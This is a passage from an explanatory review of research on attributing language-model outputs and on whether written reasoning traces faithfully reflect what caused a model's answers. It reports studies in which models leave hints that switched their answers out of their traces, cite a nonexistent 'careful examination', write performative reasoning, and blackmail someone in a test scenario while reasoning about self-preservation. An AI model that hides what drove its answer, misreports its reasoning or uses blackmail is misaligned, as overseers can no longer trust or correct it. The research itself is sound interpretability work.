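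Deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed the highest-scoring prompt sentences first and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in every comparison, but by a smaller margin, with average improvements of 11% to 16%.

The method also relies on strong assumptions. Walker and Ewetz describe it as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a description of the model's internal computation. It assumes that influence passes along in fixed proportions, which can fail badly in a phrase like "not good", where "not" reverses the effect of "good". It also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any words that made the answer less likely. When Walker and Ewetz kept those scores, the results usually got worse, because the signs kept flipping along the paths and some values became extremely large. The shares of the prompt always add up to 1,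 so even an answer that the model would have given to almost any prompt is attributed entirely to the words of this one.

In October 2026, a method that keeps the negative scores appeared. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, explain a whole reply at once, as in the span-level setting. They run the model on the real prompt and again with the chosen words masked by end-of-text markers, and calculate the log-probability of the same reply both times:

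ΔF = log p(reply | real prompt) − log p(reply | masked prompt)

In the apple example, masking the 3 would change the log-probability of "3 + 2 = 5" by log(0.90 / 0.01), or 4.5, but would change the log-probability of the final "5" by only 0.01. The total change therefore includes the effect on the working.

DeltaTrace then splits ΔF among the masked words. It works backwards through the model, comparing each operation's values in the two runs and passing credit back in proportion to the changes. If an operation multiplies two quantities that both changed, DeltaTrace divides their joint effect equally, much as SHAP divided the interaction between "not" and "good". The scores add up to ΔF, and a negative score marks a word that counted against the reply. In one deletion test on Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. Its scores still depend on a baseline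 full of end-of-text markers, and other ways of dividing ΔF could also give scores that add up exactly.

Many commercial models return only text, without the probabilities these calculations need. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on a model's prompts and replies to identify which prompt sentences are associated with a given part of a reply. They describe the result as observational, not causal. A prompt sentence may closely match a sentence in the reply without having produced it.

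### Explaining the odds and explaining the draw

CAGE and DeltaTrace both take the reply as given. Neither explains why the model produced this reply when the same prompt could have led to another one.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use the question of who is Britain's head of state. A model might begin its answer with "The current year is" and then draw either "2021", when Elizabeth II was queen, or "2024", when Charles III was king. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

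| Year drawn | Probability | Then "Queen Elizabeth" | Then "King Charles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60% | 95% | 5% |
| 2024 | 40% | 2% | 98% |

Before the year is drawn, the probability of ending with "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 58%. One run draws "2021" and names the queen, and another draws "2024" and names the king. The prompt and the parameters are the same in both runs, so they explain the queen's 58% chance but not why the runs differ. The draw of "2021" explains why that chance rose to 95% in the first run.

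A regression also leaves the outcome uncertain. The loan model gives the applicant a 57% risk of default, and its coefficients don't show whether this borrower will default. But the model's output is only the 57%, and the default is a separate event. A language model makes random draws while producing its output, and the text after each draw depends on the result.

The final answer alone can hide how uncertain the outcome was earlier in the text. In the first run, the model gives "Queen Elizabeth" a probability of 95% when it reaches the name. That looks like confidence, but a few words earlier the odds were close to even.

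Bigelow and colleagues looked for such forks in GPT-3.5. They generated one reply to a question, went back to each position, and substituted each of the other tokens that had been reasonably likely there. After each substitution, they let the model finish the text many times and recorded the final answers. For one question, the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token. From then on, nearly all continuations ended with another actress, Mia Sara. Some forks occurred at tokens that seem unlikely to affect the answer, such as punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who".

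GPT-3.5 is an old model, but *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) cites several later studies in which single tokens at critical points changed how a model reasoned and what it concluded. In such cases, an explanation that attributes the output only to the prompt would be incomplete. Greedy decoding avoids random sampling by always choosing the most probable token, but a small change in the probabilities can still change which token that is.

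### Replaying the same random numbers

Researchers can find out what the same run would have produced under another prompt by reusing its random numbers. The Gumbel-max trick does this by adding a stored random number to each token's logit and choosing the token with the highest total.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) saved the state of the random number generator at every position so that they could recreate the same numbers. They had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who seeks a golden island and ends up alone and full of regret. Then they changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh random numbers, the story diverged after a few words. With the original numbers, it matched the first version for longer, but Maeve wished for a lost love and got a happy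 ending. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

The result from one story could be a fluke, so Chatzi and colleagues also made 4,000 single-token changes to replies from Llama and a Mistral model. Reusing the same random numbers kept the rest of the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did.

Chatzi and colleagues then used the method to look for bias. Llama generated records of fictional people, including their sex, occupation and income, and the researchers changed the sex in each record and replayed the rest. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. Comparing the original records would have missed this, because men and women had the same median income. The researchers also measured the direct effect of sex on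 income by holding everything between the two fixed, including occupation. The direct effect can differ from the total effect, as it did for smoking and strokes.

If nobody saved the random numbers used to generate a text, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* draws plausible ones. At each position, the token in the text must have had the highest total of logit plus random number, so the method first draws a value for that total. It then draws lower totals for all the other tokens. Subtracting each token's logit from its total leaves a set of random numbers that would have produced the text. Many sets would have produced the same text, so the method gives a range of possible alternatives.

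The paper applies this to a GPT-2 model that the researchers had edited to place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the original model had put the museum in Paris and generated what the edited model would have written with the same random numbers. Only about 55% of the new sentences mentioned Rome. Other details also changed, and in one sentence the Louvre's founder went from a Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to a Pope Hadrian in 1108. Comparing each original sentence with its new version revealed these side effects of the edit, which would be harder to see if the sentences also differed by chance.

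### Same probabilities, different answers

These results depend on the assumption that the Gumbel-max trick is the right description of the draw. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, who proposed the method for questions such as whether a patient would have survived under another treatment, show how much can hang on this. Their example has four possible outcomes, which could be a model's replies when asked for its favorite color:

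| Reply | Original prompt | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 25% | 0% |
| Blue | 25% | 25% |
| Green | 30% | 25% |
| Purple | 20% | 50% |

Suppose the model replied "blue". A common way to draw a token is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, pick a random point and take the token it lands on. In the order of the table, "blue" covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.50, so the point must have been there. Under the changed prompt, "green" covers that stretch, so the reply would have been "green". But if "purple" comes before "green" on the line, "purple" covers that stretch and would have been the reply.

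The Gumbel-max trick gives a third answer. The reply would have had about a 77% chance of staying "blue", a 23% chance of becoming "purple", and no chance of becoming "green".

All three methods draw each color with exactly the probabilities in the table, so the frequencies would fit all three equally well no matter how many times someone ran the two prompts. That is why Oberst and Sontag say that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data".

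If a developer knows which method the software used and has saved the random numbers, there is a definite answer for that program. But that answer may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with what the model learned.

Oberst and Sontag prefer the Gumbel-max trick because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, which means the outcome can switch only to one whose probability has increased relative to that of the original. "Green" became less likely while "blue" stayed the same, so this property rules out a switch from "blue" to "green". *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* adds a mathematical argument. If an independent random number from the same distribution is added to each token's score, and the token with the highest total is chosen, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces the softmax probabilities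 when there are more than two tokens.

These are good reasons for a convention, but they don't establish what would have happened. Other methods are also stable in this sense and can give different answers. Stability also favors the original text by design. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying the random numbers always makes the observed token more likely than in a fresh run. In the example, "blue" goes from 25% to 77%. So part of any resemblance between a replayed story and the original comes from the method. Chatzi and colleagues checked this by also using the line method on Llama. The replayed texts were still closer to the originals than fresh ones were, but less close than with the Gumbel-max trick.

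### Feedback with fixed coefficients

Statisticians have used autoregressive models for decades to forecast series such as prices and sales. These models also feed each output back in as an input, so feedback alone doesn't make an output hard to explain. Suppose a shop's monthly sales follow

sales = 30 + 0.5 × (last month's sales) + 0.2 × (sales two months ago) + shock

where the shock is whatever the model can't predict. If sales have been steady at 100 and come to 110 in March, the shock in March was 10. It adds 5 to April's sales. It adds 4.5 to May's, of which 2 comes directly from March and 2.5 by way of April. By the following March, only about 0.3 is left.

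CAGE adds up direct and indirect influence in the same way. But the shop's coefficients of 0.5 and 0.2 apply in every month and to shocks of any size, so the analyst can calculate the effect of a shock in advance. CAGE has to estimate a new table of influences for every text, and changing even one word may make that table wrong.

The analyst can also work out the shocks exactly from the shop's records and the coefficients. Only a shock of 10 fits March's figure, and subtracting its effects shows what later sales would have been without it, assuming the later shocks would have been the same. A token gives much less information about the random numbers behind it, because it shows only that its total was the highest.

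The effect of a token also doesn't have to fade. Once a model has written "2021", every later sentence about the monarch may follow from it. The same token would hardly matter if the user had asked for the capital of France. The effect of "2021" therefore depends on the rest of the text, whereas a shock of 10 adds 5 to the next month's sales in any year.

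## Does the reasoning a model writes cause its answer?

A reasoning trace becomes part of the context, so it can affect the answer just as "2021" led to "Queen Elizabeth". But the prompt is still in the context too, and the model may take the answer from there while the trace makes no difference. So there are two possible routes:

prompt → trace → answer

prompt → answer

Suppose a user asks a model how many apples Tom has if he starts with 3 and buys 2 more, and the model writes "3 + 2 = 5" before answering. The model may get its answer from that line or directly from the numbers in the prompt. A reader can't tell which from the written reasoning, because the text could be the same either way.

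### Separating the two routes

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they ask how much of smoking's effect on strokes comes from raising blood pressure. They use mediation analysis, which divides the total effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a part that doesn't. For a language model, the cause is a change of prompt and the mediator is the trace. Suppose the prompt says that Tom has either 3 or 4 apples, and the probability of answering "5" is as follows:

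| Prompt | With the trace written for 3 apples | With the trace written for 4 apples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 apples | 98% | 30% |
| 4 apples | 85% | 2% |

Changing the prompt from 4 to 3 apples and letting the model write a new trace raises the probability from 2% to 98%, a total effect of 96 points. *Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) defines the natural indirect effect as the effect of changing only the mediator, from its value without the treatment to its value with it. Here the mediator is the trace. Swapping it while the prompt still says 4 apples raises the probability to 85%, an indirect effect of 83 points. Changing the prompt as well adds a natural direct effect of 13 points. The two add up to the total effect, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains. The split depends on the order of the changes, as it did for "not" and "good". If the prompt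 changes before the trace, the direct effect is 28 points and the indirect effect is 68.

Researchers can observe the mixed cells of such a table for a language model by pasting a trace into a different prompt. They can't do this in studies of people, because nobody knows what blood pressure a smoker would have had as a nonsmoker. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) pasted traces this way for 40 multiple-choice questions. They chose traces in which a DeepSeek model, given a hint toward a wrong answer, reached that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they pasted longer and longer portions of each trace into the same question without the hint, and had the model continue. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

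That increase doesn't show how much the hint shaped the trace, since any trace that ends in a wrong answer probably contains arguments for that answer. Better evidence is that the word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026), Jia, Benton and Easley use the two routes to define three requirements for a faithful trace. The trace must be sufficient to predict the answer. It must be complete, meaning that the prompt adds no further information about the answer. It must also be necessary, meaning that changing the trace would change the answer. To test completeness and necessity, they stop the answer's tokens from attending to either the prompt or the trace and measure how the answer's probabilities shift. They also measure how sharply the answer responds to small changes in the numbers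 that represent each token.

However, blocking attention to the prompt doesn't isolate the words of the trace. The model computed the activations at the trace's positions while attending to the prompt, so they may carry information that the words don't. The measures also disagreed when Jia and colleagues compared two models. Judges had found that one model's traces acknowledged the influence of a hint 89.4% of the time, against 54.3% for the other's. The measures of responsiveness ranked the first model as more faithful, but blocking attention to the trace gave the opposite ranking. With only two models, any measure had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

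In a more informative experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems that came with a guess, which was right 75% of the time. They then changed the guessed number either in the prompt or in the trace. With ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, the copy in the prompt influenced the answer more as training went on. When only the trace's tokens contributed directly to the updates, the copy in the trace had about as much influence as the one in the prompt, or more. How much the answer relies on the trace rather than directly on the prompt therefore depends partly on how the model was trained.

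### Cutting the trace short

Most tests of written reasoning come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They studied an Anthropic assistant with 175 billion parameters, whose reasoning traces averaged four sentences. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after the full trace, the rest of the trace probably didn't determine that answer.

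In another test, they inserted an error into the reasoning and let the model continue. One question says that 30% of a population own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population do. When they changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and then chose 4.67%.

The results differed greatly between sets of questions. In the table, a score of zero means the intervention never changed the answer. The score is higher if the answer changes often and still changes late in the trace.

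| Questions | Cutting short | Inserting an error | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the answer to more than 60% of the algebra questions but fewer than 10% of the easy science ones. On the logic questions, it affected answers without making them more accurate. Lanham and colleagues also replaced whole traces with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace doesn't come only from the extra computation that more tokens allow. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, perhaps because the larger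 model could often answer without a trace.

Current reasoning models, which companies train to write long traces, also often keep writing after the answer is settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways: by asking the model to answer immediately, by using a probe (a small program trained to predict the answer from activations), and by having another language model judge whether the text so far had settled on an answer.

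On MMLU, the probe and the immediate answers were already accurate near the start, long before the text revealed a decision. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had put more than 90% on one option from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it differed less between the two datasets, at 0.435 and 0.227.

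Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in its answer but the text doesn't show it. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was 95% confident, the model used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy.

Later reasoning can still affect the answer, though. *VERS* (2026) asked a model for its current answer after every paragraph of its reasoning trace and counted the answer as settled when it was the same four times in a row. Returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points. Stopping the trace but letting the model write out a reply lowered it by only 3.9 points. The extra reasoning helped most when the settled answer was wrong. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that in nearly all the models it tested, the final answer became more probable as the model received more of its trace, which suggests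 that the models were using the trace.

### Errors that the model repairs

Cutting a trace short tests whether the answer depends on the rest of it, while inserting an error tests whether the answer depends on the trace's content. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine reasoning models on problems that all of them could solve. They altered each trace at one of five points and had the model continue eight times. The seven types of change included wrong steps, invented facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia.

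The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations were correct. In one case, the researchers inserted a passage about slavery into a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote that the passage was unrelated to its problem and went back to the number. But recovery could take a lot of extra text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made most models' traces more than 50% longer, and the smallest model's more than seven times as long.

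Paraphrasing did more consistent harm than the errors, even though it kept the meaning. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, but their model wrote short traces. In the newer models, the share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15% to about 8% after a paraphrase. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the models continued in the more confident style and checked themselves less. Traces also became about 60% shorter in three models, but more than tripled in length in two others. So the wording of a trace can affect the answer even when its facts stay the same.

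A model that recovers from an error in its reasoning trace may have ignored the trace, or it may have used the trace and corrected the error. To try to separate these cases, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted errors into correct traces and had a language model judge whether the model being tested ignored each error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. The share of recoveries classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. The rate of wrong answers was the same under all the instructions, so the main results rely on that rate.

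For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose with the difficulty of the questions:

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Wrong answers after an inserted error |
|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The school math problems had received wrong numbers, while the others had received false statements, so the kind of error could have explained the difference. To check, Jia and Mu also put wrong numbers into harder arithmetic problems, and these errors misled the model 64.5% of the time. False statements in school math problems misled it only 6.5% of the time. Difficulty also mattered within MMLU, where the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for questions about global facts.

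How difficult a question is depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate on all three sets and followed errors more often on all of them. A small DeepSeek reasoning model followed them much less, at most 16.8% of the time. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the software sometimes marked correct answers as wrong. People who checked a random sample found a rate of 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, where the software had found 44%. That was still higher than the 15% they found on MMLU and the 0% on school math. The study also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But Jia and Mu agree with Lanham and colleagues and with Boppana and colleagues that models rely more on their traces when they can't easily answer without them.

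### Edits the model would never write

Some sentences inserted into a model's reasoning assert that a particular option is clearly correct. The model may follow such a sentence because it sounds authoritative, even if the model's own reasoning had little effect on its answers. It may also ignore a sentence because it doesn't fit the surrounding text. In either case, the edit provides little evidence about the reasoning the model originally wrote.

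Macar and colleagues compared artificial and natural edits to a model's reasoning in scenarios where the model could threaten to expose someone's private affairs. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Some were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from another reasoning trace by the same model. None changed the rate of blackmail much. The researchers then had the model write many possible next sentences and picked ones with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated blackmail.

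Redundancy can hide causes too. Suppose the model would normally copy Tom's 5 apples from its trace. If we delete "3 + 2 = 5", it can work out the sum again from the prompt, and the answer stays the same. The deleted line was part of how the model reached its answer in the original run, but the test gives it no effect. (Deleting "great" from a review that also contains "wonderful" causes the same problem.)

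Macar and colleagues deal with part of this by regenerating the trace until a sentence's idea no longer appears anywhere, then measuring how the outcome changes. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. But this method can't remove a redundant route to the answer that the model never writes down.

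### Which steps made the difference?

Resampling can also give each step a score. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, published in September, define a step's importance as

importance = P(same final answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | trace before the step)

Each probability is an estimate from having the model continue 50 times. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The probability of its eventual answer didn't change the first time, but it rose from about 52% to 94% the second time, when the model found a wrong sign in a coordinate.

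Like the contributions in the loan table, these scores add up exactly. Each step starts from the probability the previous one reached, so if the eventual answer has a probability of 40% before the trace and 100% after it, the steps' scores add up to 60 points, apart from sampling error. But the scores apply only to that one trace, and calculating them requires running the model many times.

Readers can't reliably tell from the text which reasoning steps affect the answer. Only about 2% of steps changed the answer's probability by a clear margin of more than 10 percentage points. When Du and colleagues asked language models to find these steps, the best model reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the estimates. Models trained specifically for the task reached about half of that maximum when the final answer was wrong, but only 10–20% when it was right. The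 tests mostly used math traces from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may write more revealing traces.

A necessary step can still get a low score. If the model would write "3 + 2 = 5" in every continuation, the probability of the right answer is already high before it writes the line, so the line scores zero. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how much a step changes what one should expect.

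When researchers turned on a small Qwen model's thinking mode, the share of responses likely to be correct from the first step onward rose from 24% to 61%. They concluded that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to respond. But each continuation included the rest of the reasoning, so the model may only have become better at reaching the answer by writing out its reasoning. Asking the model for an immediate answer would distinguish these possibilities.

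### A cause is not a transcript

A reasoning trace that changes the answer is part of the computation, but it may still describe that computation poorly. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues this with an analogy. If you were solving a problem on a whiteboard while your memory was wiped every ten seconds, and you could add only one word each time, you would write down what you needed to continue. Your notes might leave out most of your thinking or use abbreviations only you understood.

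They also use the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, as an example. A program can write out this list by calculating each number from those before it. Another program might work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third might add 10 to every number it writes, producing 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Changing an entry in any of these lists could change the final result, even though the first list leaves out the formula, the second also leaves out half the numbers, and the third gives the wrong numbers.

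Levy and colleagues show what models can do, but they don't show that models usually do it. Paraphrasing the reasoning should break any code hidden in its exact wording, yet Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing barely reduced accuracy. The accuracy losses in newer models could be a sign of such a code, but the drop in self-checking is a simpler explanation.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, November 2026) provides some direct evidence about how well the apparent logic of a trace matches what the model relies on. It identifies the earlier steps that each step logically needs, then measures how much the model's predictions also depend on the rest of the trace. Some of that extra dependence may be harmless, such as keeping the same notation. On math problems and questions that combine several facts, the model tended to be less certain of answers with more extra dependence,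 but those answers were not consistently more likely to be wrong. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the steps its trace presents as the argument.

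## Do the reasons a model states name what caused its answer?

A reasoning trace can affect an answer and still leave out what mattered most. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. Normally the model works out that the third side is 13 cm and answers 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may write the same steps but copy the 32 as its answer, without mentioning that line.

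### Four conditions for a faithful trace

Barez and colleagues set four conditions that a faithful trace should meet:

1. Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
2. Causal dependence: the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other motive.
3. Completeness: the trace discloses every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
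4. Soundness: the reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as those of logic or law.

Tests that edit the trace, like those in the previous section, mainly check relevance and dependence. Completeness is harder to check because a trace has no total to compare its reasons against, so a trace that omits the main cause can still read like a complete argument. In the loan table, deleting the row for missed payments would make the omission obvious, because the other rows would add up to −1.3 instead of 0.3.

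Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. The second statement seems right. If a model gives a wrong answer because it added two numbers incorrectly, a trace that contains the mistake is more faithful than one that corrects it.

### Planting a cause

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons are complete by adding a possible cause themselves. They ask the model the same multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

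Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, which Barez and colleagues describe, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave detailed reasons for the choice but never mentioned the ordering. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

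*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace was not necessarily a complete one.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. The five text hints switched the answer 10,276 times. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint.

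| Kind of hint | What the prompt claims | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag labeled as the answer key contains this option | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grading | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
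| Unauthorized access | Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that suggested breaking rules more often than hints that relied on social pressure. Acknowledgment rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

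Some of the switches may have happened by chance, and in those cases the hint had no influence for the trace to mention. Such switches were probably rare, because the sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the first position, produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs. Chance switches would distort the figure for the consistency hint most, because it switched the fewest answers of the other five.

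### One model, five figures

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the share that Chen and colleagues had found. Other studies of the same model disagree even more. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints much more often than other models. Barez and colleagues give their figures as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length. Young describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles with either harmful or helpful hints.

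| Study | Hints | Acknowledged by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Several kinds of cue | 59% |
| Young | The same six kinds, worded more explicitly | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful hints | Under 2% |

Young suggests three reasons why the results differ from those of Chen and colleagues: the more explicit wording, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

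The definition of acknowledgment alone can greatly change the result. Young also classified the traces by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes" and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. By this method, 97.3% of the traces acknowledged the professor's opinion. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the same traces depended on that hint, the figure was 53.9%. A trace may mention the professor and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning, and whether that counts as naming the cause depends on how strict the definition is.

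In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% of traces and no final answers. Young describes this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whether or not it concerns the hint. Someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

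### Contradictions without a hint

Hint experiments use artificial prompts, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions that arise without hints. It used 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. The correct answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other, so a model that gives both the same answer must get one wrong. Each of fifteen models answered every question ten times.

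Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs. One trace contained the correct argument that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. By that argument, the answer to the reverse question should be "yes", but the model answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. One of those traces contained the argument that places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Neither trace mentioned the order of the places in the question, which was the only thing that had changed.

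Arcuschin and colleagues call a pair of questions unfaithful only if it meets three criteria. The model must be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other. Its answers to similar questions must lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5%. That lean must favor the wrong answer to the question the model gets wrong more often. In the river example, the model was right 99% of the time on one question and at most 37% on the other, and a general lean toward "no" would explain the difference.

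By these criteria, 13.49% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with limited reasoning. A regression can't contradict itself in this way, because it applies the same coefficients to every input. A language model's stated reasons may sound like general rules, but the model won't necessarily apply them to the next question.

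Some of the contradictions could have an innocent cause, because changing the order of a question might change which facts the model recalls. It might, for example, give a film different release dates in the two traces. In a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs used the same kind of argument with different facts. In about 18%, the facts stayed consistent and the argument changed, which a difference in recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

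The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Removing ambiguous questions lowered the range from 3.2–19.6% in earlier versions of the study to 0.04–13.5%, but the researchers estimate that about 2% of the questions are still ambiguous, which is more than DeepSeek-R1's entire rate. Claude's very low rate is also partly due to responses stating that it lacked the information to answer. When the researchers raised its reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, these responses became less common, and it sometimes gave made-up reasons for an answer instead.

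These percentages measure something different from those in the hint experiments. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, and about 75% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces for those answers left the hint out. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including those where the model had no bias to disclose, and flagged only large and systematic contradictions, so their 0.04% doesn't contradict the 75%. Young's figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the denominator matters. Hints changed about 41% of its answers, and about 25% of the traces for those answers didn't acknowledge the hint, which is about 10% of all the answers it gave after a hint.

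Arcuschin and colleagues also found gaps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1, tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then declared that no larger n works, citing a "careful examination of the constraints". The answer is right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model classified the step as invalid.

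This doesn't prove that the model had a hidden proof. It may have guessed from one failed example, in which case the trace shows the real basis for the answer, but the model describes it dishonestly. Either way, a reader can find the fault without access to the model. A reader can also find the fault when a trace gives a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. But when a trace leaves out a hint that the model used, a reader can't tell from the trace that anything is missing.

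### Who relies on traces?

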